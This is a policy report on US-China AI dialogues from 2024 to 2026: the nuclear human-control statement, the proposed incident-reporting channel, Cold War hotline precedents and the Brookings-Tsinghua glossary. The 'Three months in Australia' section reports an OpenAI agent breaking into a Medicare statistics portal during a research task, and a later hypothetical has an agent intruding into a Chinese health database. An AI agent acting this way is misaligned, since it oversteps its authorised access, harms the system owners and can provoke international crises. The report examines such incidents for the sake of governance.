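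It is less clear whether the Geneva talks led to the nuclear statement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, treats the statement as a product of those talks. But Báo Gia Lai reports that the officials in Geneva do not seem to have discussed nuclear decisions. The statement may have come more from separate preparations for the Lima summit, where the two sides agreed to it despite considerable disagreement. Xi attacked American export controls at the start of the same 90-minute meeting, and Biden's advisers were already urging the incoming Trump administration to keep them.

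### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, and that the two countries would set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. It did not mention AI.

The written commitment came from Beijing on May 19. Answering a question at a daily briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no agenda, date or list of participants.

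The American account came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In the remarks that TAG24 and Xinhua quote, Guo spoke about developing and governing AI for the good of humanity, but did not use the word "protocol" or mention non-state actors. Bessent ranked the AI talks among the trip's three most important achievements, which makes their absence from the fact sheet even stranger.

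The two accounts also differed on other subjects. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) calls the outcome a "mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine. The ambiguity let AI talks begin, but it also left each side free to expect a different agenda.

In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society suggests that Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos, a model that found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, gave Beijing a new reason to want the talks. Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, but then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. That gives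 Beijing a practical motive to discuss misuse and crisis communication, though Lee adds that China also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead.

Bessent indicated that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but the first meeting came about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit. In July, when the talks were still at least six weeks away, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials expected to meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

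### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20. American officials told reporters that the two had met mainly to discuss AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they were setting up a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue", that they had agreed to meet again, and that the United States had proposed a mechanism for notifying each other. By contrast, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries Xinhua's report, describes consultations on trade and the economy and mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

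Trump then seemed to rule out anything ambitious. On September 24, the day he received Xi, he wrote on social media that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the US Department of Justice. In his speech at the White House welcome, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control. That seems different from the position Trump attributed to China.

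Both governments published the results after the summit ended on September 25. Their texts are closer on the main points than those of any earlier summit. In the table, the White House wording comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese wording comes from The Straits Times and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
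|---|---|---|
| Forum | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" | A "China-US AI Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | The two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

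The governments disagree only about what to call AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence" as much as almost everyone else did. China's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. In a separate statement, it said it attached importance to the American position, but it kept using "artificial intelligence" itself. This in effect permits the Americans to use their own word. The difference probably does little harm while each government publishes its own text, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If the two governments ever draft a joint document, they will have to make clear that an "SI incident" can involve today's AI.

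Neither text limits what anyone may build or do with AI. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks results this modest may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees some value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That memorandum could matter for military AI, because Bessent and He, who lead the AI Dialogue, both work on economic policy. Their appointment gives the Dialogue leaders with direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva talks lacked, and also ties it to the trade talks. Sun said in May, in an AFP report carried by TAG24, that leaving chip exports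 to separate meetings could improve the atmosphere, but the same two men now handle both subjects.

The governments have not settled when their dialogue began. In 2024 China called the Geneva meeting the first in a series. Li Yan (李豔), in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, presents the Washington agreement as a continuation of the channel that Xi and Biden opened in 2023. Li heads an institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank. The Taiwanese news site UDN counts the New York talks as the first round, and a dialogue whose count restarts with each American president is not yet a standing forum.

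### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met on November 19 in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting that year. Xinhua's account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called on the two countries to coordinate more closely against its safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account attributes this call to Xi without presenting it as an agreement between the presidents, and it contains no military commitment.

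Everything more specific came from Americans speaking to reporters. On the day of the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it would be good to have at least some minimal limits. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (Zhang 張, 2026) reports that when the interviewer asked what the minimum was, Trump said they had not discussed definitions.

The next day, at the White House, Trump went further, saying, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win, and notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. In September he had said that his guardrail was the Justice Department, and during the APEC summit he had said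 he opposed any "globalist regulation" of super intelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may mean something very light by "guardrails".

Also on November 20, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this a major achievement of the trip and said competition over AI would not affect it. But VOA points out that the agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

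Bessent may have been describing, in more concrete terms, what Xi has said publicly about human control. If so, the two governments may have quite different ideas of what they agreed to, because Xi's phrase covers all AI without committing the Chinese armed forces to anything specific, while Bessent's version would restrict how both countries fight. Until Beijing confirms the military understanding, it is best treated as an American official's report of a conversation.

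### What would count as human control?

The 2024 nuclear commitment and the 2026 military understanding both depend on undefined terms. The nuclear commitment is narrower and easier to interpret. A nuclear strike is the end of a sequence: sensors pick up a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, advisers prepare options, a leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. A promise to keep human control over "the decision" clearly covers the leader's choice but may not cover the steps before it. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered retaliation ten minutes later, a human would have made the decision, and the commitment would have done nothing to prevent the disaster.

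Banning AI from the whole sequence would close that gap, but Sun considers a total ban unrealistic for nuclear command, control and communications systems. He proposes that China and the United States agree on "red lines" for those systems. They would then have to decide which steps a machine may help with, and at which steps a person must confirm its work from other evidence.

Bessent's military understanding is harder to pin down because he described it in three ways in one interview:

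- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These versions of the rule would permit different things. Many warships have defences that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Such a system would break the first version but probably not the others. A commander who launched a thousand drones and let software choose their targets would satisfy the last version, since a human launched the operation, but would break the first and arguably the second.

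The word "major" is also a problem, because an operation's size is a poor guide to its danger. An unmanned boat that fired on a single patrol vessel near Taiwan would be a small operation, but it could start a war. An AI agent that shut down a city's power grid would involve no troops. Defining "major" by likely consequences would fit the purpose better, but people would have to judge those consequences in advance, often in a hurry.

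The weakest word is "involved", which could describe an officer who studies a target and chooses to strike it, one who can veto a strike the machine has chosen, or one who switched the system on that morning. If software recommends 120 targets an hour and one officer has to approve each of them, a human is involved in every strike but can check very little in the 30 seconds available per target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make.

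#### Why nobody can check

Neither commitment includes inspections, required reports or a complaints procedure. Adding them would be difficult even if both governments wanted to. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether a person or a program chose a target. The evidence is in the software and procedures of some of the two countries' most secret systems. Inspecting these would reveal even more than inspecting a data centre, and the owner could change the software after the inspectors left. A missile strike during a war would not provide evidence either, since the damage is the same whoever chose the target.

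Verification matters more for conventional combat than for nuclear weapons, because each country had its own reasons to make the nuclear promise. In conventional fighting, the side that lets software decide may act first and win. Each government would then be tempted to reduce the human role and would suspect the other of having already done so. The military understanding does not yet have a text that could be verified.

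#### Proposals to make the commitments precise

Chinese scholars have mostly suggested building on the nuclear statement. Sun would extend it to Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations, and add detailed methods for assessing and controlling risk, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants red lines for AI in nuclear command. She insists on reciprocity, and says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. This constrains any American attempt to turn Bessent's words into a text for Beijing to sign. Li suggests red lines for high-risk behaviour more generally, and warnings about incidents.

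American proposals put more weight on testing and on working through cases. In its roadmap for the dialogue, Brookings called for an understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions, which the presidents largely adopted a year later. It also proposed common expectations of how rigorously each military should test AI systems before using them, but nobody has officially taken up that idea. Such expectations would be somewhat easier to monitor than a promise about human control, because the two sides could exchange descriptions of their testing procedures without revealing the systems. Neither side could be sure, however, that the other followed its stated procedures.

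Liao argues that experts have not yet worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error could trigger a war or make one worse. He calls this homework that should come before "a terrible price". Xiao has made a compatible proposal for joint or parallel exercises on AI risks and a dialogue on terminology. For instance, officials could discuss an invented case in which software wrongly reports a missile attack, and each side could explain when a person would have to confirm the warning. They could learn where their ideas of human control differ without discussing any real system. This seems a better first step than arguing over a general definition of "major".

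Nuclear talks that include Russia may offer a chance to pursue Sun's idea of extending the nuclear commitment. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met together for the first time during the November trip, and KJZZ reports that they agreed to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. A statement on human control would suit such talks, since Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and took no part in the Lima agreement. But the leaders have agreed only to more talks, and KJZZ does not mention AI as part of the plan.

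### The November session and the G20 in Miami

In September, the two governments agreed to hold another session of the Dialogue in November. On November 21, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27 and that officials were preparing it as part of their trade consultations. The officials had worked out the agenda and participants online and in person. As of December 5, it is unclear whether the session took place. The Shenzhen summit is not a substitute, because two presidents with a crowded agenda cannot do the Dialogue's detailed work. The timing was awkward in any case, because Trump announced joint guardrails a week before the planned meeting of the officials who would presumably have to design them.

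There is also little evidence that the incident channel is operating, though the two governments have agreed in writing to create one. In a speech on November 10, Bessent described a direct line for reporting serious incidents as part of his plans for the Dialogue, but he did not say whether it was operating, according to VOA. There has been no clear sign since then that it has opened.

Trump and Xi have a fourth chance to meet this year at the December G20 summit of large economies, which Trump is hosting at his golf club in Doral, near Miami, and Xi plans to attend. The AI document going to the leaders is the Carolina Principles, non-binding guidelines that the United States proposed and every G20 member, including China and Russia, endorsed at a ministerial meeting in North Carolina. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the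 principles call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators for it and consider the costs of delaying useful products.

If the leaders adopt them, the United States and China will have another written agreement on AI, but it will be about restraining regulators. It will not turn Trump's guardrails or Bessent's military understanding into commitments. Trump and Xi would need their own text to do that, and neither government has announced one for Miami.

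## How would a channel for reporting AI incidents work?

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September still has no published rules. In early October, Bessent said that he would propose a notification process and that he thought Beijing would accept it (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

A channel for reporting AI incidents has to handle six steps: detecting an incident, deciding whether it is serious enough to report, choosing what to disclose, sending it in a form the other government can trust, getting that government's answer, and following up on both sides. The Straits Times quotes investor Stephen Wu as saying that the real questions are what counts as an incident and who sits at each end. The governments would also have to settle how soon a notice is due, how companies report to their own government, and whether sending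 a notice counts as admitting fault.

### What earlier warning systems required

The best-known model is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to create in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Senator Maria Cantwell wants to model a US-China line on it, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. The original was a teletype link, not the red telephone of popular imagination. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators had an exact text to work from, and operators tested the line every hour. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were heading for the Egyptian coast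 only to investigate an attack on a US Navy ship, the Liberty. An AI channel would mostly carry similar messages, explaining an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusions.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger, Soviet and American warships harassing each other. It banned simulated attacks and generally required three to five days' warning of activities that would endanger ships or aircraft. The navies also used their attachés to tell each other about collisions, and met every year to review what had gone wrong.

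In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet Defence Ministry. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes today's centers as a secure, 24-hour link for messages about arms control agreements. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. According to War on the Rocks, the centers began handling cyber crises in 2013, and President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

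A treaty on nuclear power may be a closer fit for AI. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which China and the United States later joined. If an accident could send significant radiation across a border, the country where it happened must notify the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and then keep adding information, including the likely cause. The duty covers accidents involving private operators under the country's jurisdiction as well as state facilities. Reporting is voluntary for accidents outside the convention's scope, including those with nuclear weapons.

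These precedents share the weakness that each government decides for itself whether it has something to report. But the other side may find out about an incident anyway, as Sweden did, and a government that expects this has a reason to report it first.

### From detection to follow-up

Governments have more trouble detecting incidents with AI than with missiles because they do not run the AI systems. Al-Sayed points out that the risk reduction centers carry notices about states' own actions, whereas private companies own frontier AI, and some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

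Neither the United States nor China has a complete system for reporting AI incidents. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, though some states have passed reporting laws. A White House accord with the industry commits companies to find and fix safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them. A federal task force is designing a reporting system, but it isn't a regulator and cannot enforce one. China has more legal power over its companies but splits it among several agencies. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of the same article, adds that many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs. The two governments could open a channel before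 fixing these gaps, but it would carry only what companies chose to report.

The two sides would also have to decide which incidents to report. Triolo suggests an agent's unauthorised access to websites as the trigger. This is broader than the serious physical or economic harm that Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* mentions a third test, whether the other side could mistake an event for an attack. This test fits the channel's purpose best, because an intrusion into a military network might start a crisis even if it did no damage. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad financial advice could do great damage without anyone suspecting a foreign government.

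Some incidents would be hard to classify under any definition. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) recounts one from a CNN report. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to help interpret intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board the ship when someone found the mistake. No AI system had broken into anything, and nobody was harmed. The US government would have been reluctant to tell China about the mistake because the intelligence drew on secret intercepts. Governments would probably not follow a rule that required them to report such cases. One solution, based on the nuclear convention, is to require governments to report a short list of incidents and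 invite them to report others.

Beijing will also want to know what the channel excludes. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), China's state broadcaster called in a post for distinguishing genuine security threats from mere technological competition. Accusations of distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, would count as competition, and including them would turn an emergency channel into another forum for trade disputes.

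Officials then have to decide what to disclose. A useful first notice could give the time of the incident, the internet addresses involved, the task the agent was working on and whether it is still running. It need not explain how the model works or why its safeguards failed. Disclosure is harder if the agent got in through an unknown software flaw. The victim needs to know about the flaw, but the sender's own systems may have it too, and the notice would show a rival how to exploit it. Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

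A government may also stay silent for fear of admitting fault. Under the nuclear convention, governments report the facts, and other law determines who pays. An AI agreement could say that a government accepts no legal responsibility by sending a notice. That would not protect the company involved. After OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach, the Australian government began examining whether anyone had committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Companies would have less reason to hide incidents if the law punished late reporting more heavily than the incident itself.

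Someone must be on duty to send and receive incident notices. Triolo suggests technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. These ideas are compatible if one technical desk in each capital receives every notice and has standing orders about whom to alert. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He can supervise these desks but cannot staff them around the clock.

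The recipient also has to be able to confirm that a message is authentic. For the 1963 hotline, each country made its own coding tapes and delivered them through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its best encryption. Two AI desks could similarly exchange digital keys in person. Written messages are safer than calls because software can now imitate an official's voice. The link should not depend on networks that a runaway AI agent might have disrupted.

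The deadline for a notice has to run from when the government learns of the incident, because it cannot report what its companies have not told it. Companies need a separate deadline for informing the government. The first notice will often be incomplete. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that Jiang's hotline would let officials clarify whether an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last category is especially valuable because it lets a government give notice before it knows what happened.

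The receiving side should send an automatic receipt within minutes and a considered answer separately, which may take a day. The two sides could then follow up with annual reviews like those under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Center for American Progress proposed starting with a technical briefing for Chinese officials on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, followed by questions. This would have been a low-risk rehearsal, since the attack was already public.

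### Calls that nobody answered

Washington and Beijing already have crisis lines, and their record is poor. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing there. For hours, Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls.

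The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link, but a link does not ensure that the other side will take a call. On February 4, 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and Beijing refused. Christian Ruhl's article on the US-China hotline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) is titled "Beijing is unavailable to take your call".

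China's defence ministry explained the refusal in 2023 by saying that the United States had used force against a civilian airship and so had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That reflects a wider view in Beijing that trust should come before crisis mechanisms, while American officials tend to think the mechanisms matter most when trust is missing. Chinese strategists also worry that a reliable crisis line would make the United States more comfortable sending ships and aircraft close to China. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger, which is why China suspended several military dialogues in 2022. A Chinese officer who does answer may have no authority to say anything until the Communist Party's leaders have agreed on a position.

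Some of these reasons apply less to AI. The United States wants to fly near China's coast, but it does not want its companies' AI agents straying into Chinese ministries' computer systems, so a channel for AI incidents would not make a deliberate American practice safer. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the AI mechanism would not require strategic trust first, because it starts from shared vulnerabilities. This differs noticeably from Beijing's usual position.

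The problem of authority remains, which is a reason to use written notices. A government can receive a text without agreeing to a conversation, and a duty officer can confirm receipt without taking a position. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, the Americans were also asking to talk to a government that considered itself the injured party. In 2001, the two governments took 11 days to agree on a letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death without accepting responsibility for the collision. A notice that assigned no blame would at least let governments keep sharing facts while diplomats argued about the apology.

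### Three months in Australia

A real incident gives an idea of the delays. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for a test. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. The government said the portal held no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to July 18, but the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) also puts it in June.

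| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI recorded it | June 19 to August 12 | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record until its email to Services Australia | August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From the email until staff noticed it | September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours |
| From the email until staff confirmed the flaw | September 10 to 15 | 5 days |
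| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | September 10 to 19 | 9 days |
| From the email until OpenAI's technical briefing | September 10 to 22 | 12 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. ITPro reports that the company attributed its delay in notifying Australia to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI then emailed an address meant for public tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day and often found hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Australia's own systems had not detected the intrusion. KBIA reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing.

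The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and for 83 of them nobody outside OpenAI seems to have told Australia anything. A hotline between governments would not have shortened that period, because a government can only pass on what it knows. Australia could tolerate the delay because it is an American ally and the data were not very sensitive.

### The first day between Washington and Beijing

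Suppose the same thing happens in China, and an American company's agent looking for figures on hospital costs gets into a provincial government's health database. If the company takes as long as OpenAI did, Chinese security staff may well find the intrusion first. They would see traffic from American servers and signs that someone had read program files, listed others and left a small test file. OpenAI's agent did all of this in Australia, and a spy preparing to come back might do the same.

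In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction" for such cases. Al-Sayed describes a more dangerous case, in which an agent enters civilian systems entangled with military or nuclear command networks. She notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

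The table shows what the two governments would need to tell each other on the first day. The deadlines are illustrative and run from China's first message.

| By | The United States, whose company ran the agent | China, whose system the agent entered |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Confirms receipt and names a duty officer | Gives the time of the intrusion, the internet addresses and the general type of system |
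| Hour 6 | Names the company, or says it is still looking, and gives a time for shutting the agent down | Says whether it sees similar activity elsewhere, above all in military systems |
| Hour 12 | States that no government body ordered the intrusion and describes the agent's task | Confirms whether the traffic stopped at the stated time |
| Hour 24 | Describes the flaw, what the agent read, copied or left behind, and what is still unknown | Says whether this matches its own records and agrees on a time for a technical briefing |

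Some of these statements are much stronger evidence than others. A spy agency would also deny involvement, so the denial at hour 12 proves little by itself. If the traffic stops on schedule, China learns that Washington has found whoever controls the intruder, but not that the intrusion was an accident. Describing the flaw is better evidence because it lets China fix it, and a spy would rarely want to give up a way in. Records of the same agent trying to break into other websites, including American ones, would also help, since an attack aimed at China would have no reason to target those sites.

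Even all of this could not completely rule out a deliberate attack, because an intelligence agency could hide behind a company's research project. But on the first day, the channel only has to make an accident plausible enough for Beijing to wait for the technical briefing before retaliating. Washington would also need the company to answer its questions within six hours, but American oversight of AI companies is mostly voluntary.

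The reverse case is harder in one respect, because many Chinese models are open-weight. An agent based on one could attack an American hospital from a third country without any Chinese company knowing. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the channel as covering incidents that involve each country's models. Taken literally, this would make Beijing responsible for software it cannot switch off. It would make more sense to require the country where the operator is to give notice, and the country where the model was made to help identify the flaw.

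### Would either side believe the messages?

A channel could lead governments to take more risks, as safety technology can, or to think the danger is under control. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Al-Sayed fears that a channel between states would also distract from the companies whose failures caused the incident. The best response is to set up the channel and pass domestic reporting rules together, since the rules make companies accountable and produce information to share through the channel.

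Deception is a more direct problem. An attacker could send a false accident notice to gain time, and a calculation with invented numbers shows when this would work. Suppose that out of 100 intrusions, 50 are accidents and 50 are attacks. If governments detect and report 90 percent of the accidents in time, and attackers send a false notice in 30 percent of the attacks, the victims receive 45 honest notices and 15 false ones, so three in four are true. If companies are as slow as OpenAI was, and governments report only 10 percent of the accidents in time, the victims receive 5 honest notices and the same 15 false ones, so only one in four is true.

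Detection also affects what a government can infer from silence. With good detection, only 5 accidents and 35 attacks go unannounced, so a government that hears nothing has strong grounds to suspect an attack. With poor detection, 45 accidents and 35 attacks go unannounced, so silence is weak evidence either way. Fast reporting by companies therefore makes honest notices more believable but unanswered messages more dangerous. If the two governments build a channel that works well, they will have to keep answering it during crises, when Beijing has tended to stop responding.

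Russia did something similar in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when it announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. No design can prevent this, but regular test messages would at least show whether a line is broken or the other side is deliberately refusing to answer. Routinely reporting small incidents would also give staff on both sides some practice before a large one. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism is easily within reach and that the question is whether the two countries will use it effectively.

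A line between Washington and Beijing would also not have helped Australia. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council in September for a global alert system, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared incident reporting, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The nuclear accident convention already requires a country to warn every state that an accident may physically affect. Washington and Beijing could open their channel first and still write its notices in a format that other governments could use.

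## Why did unofficial dialogues continue when official talks stopped?

American and Chinese officials held no dialogue on the risks of AI between the Geneva meeting in May 2024 and the New York talks in September 2026, but private experts from the two countries kept meeting throughout. Two of their dialogues have left enough of a public record to study closely. In one, security experts published nothing for the first few years, while in the other, prominent scientists issue a signed statement after every meeting.

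### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The security experts' dialogue grew out of a July 2019 conference where Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy held a session on AI. People from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, then asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, about holding regular talks on AI and national security. Xiao recounts this in the transcript of the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The two teams first met in October 2019.

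Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said in the webinar that the founders feared an arms race in which each country built up military AI because the other was doing so. They began with only two countries because, in his view, the norms that limited the spread of nuclear weapons had started between the superpowers and were later adopted by others.

The rounds have continued at about two a year since January 2025, roughly the same rate as before, despite a trade war and a new American president. The Brookings Institution counted 11 by that month, the twelfth took place in Munich the next month, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, put the total at 14 by June 2026. The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic. The Berggruen Institute, an American think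 tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest paid for the work, according to Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

Colin Kahl, who ran the Pentagon's policy office under Biden, was leading the American team by 2025. Its members have included Jacquelyn Schneider, a specialist in war games at the Hoover Institution, and Meserole, who now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Xiao and the cybersecurity scholar Lu Chuanying regularly take part on the Chinese side, which draws on nearly 30 experts.

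The early rounds relied heavily on memos the teams sent each other about how AI systems fail, which Meserole considers some of the most useful work they did. The memos showed each team that the other understood the dangers. This matters because a government that thinks its rival does not understand them will expect the rival to rush, and will be tempted to cut corners itself.

Schneider then wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, deliberately leaving it unclear which country owned the weapon. Later games put Chinese and American experts on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, and Schneider says the differences between their choices revealed a lot about what each side feared. Ryan Hass of Brookings had the impression from the talks that the Chinese experts were more doubtful than the Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI that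 equals or surpasses human thinking) would arrive soon or at all.

#### The glossary

The dialogue's best-known product is a glossary of AI terms. Each team wrote its own definitions instead of trying to agree on shared ones, so that readers could see where the two differed. Xiao says they were encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The American half came out in August 2024, with nine more terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that at the Munich round in February 2025 the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risks and both defined nine of them.

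Some entries directly concern issues the governments have since discussed. For "meaningful human control", the Brookings Institution's *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, that they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the action is lawful, and that testing and training have made their control effective. An officer with 30 seconds to approve each target would probably fail the second requirement but would satisfy Bessent's rule that a human be "involved".

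Other entries show why definitions need checking. The American half of the glossary defines an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of the world's population, or immediately disable half the world's infrastructure or livable environment. Most researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a permanent collapse, so two negotiators could easily use it to mean different things. The glossary has no official standing and would not bind either of them.

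### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

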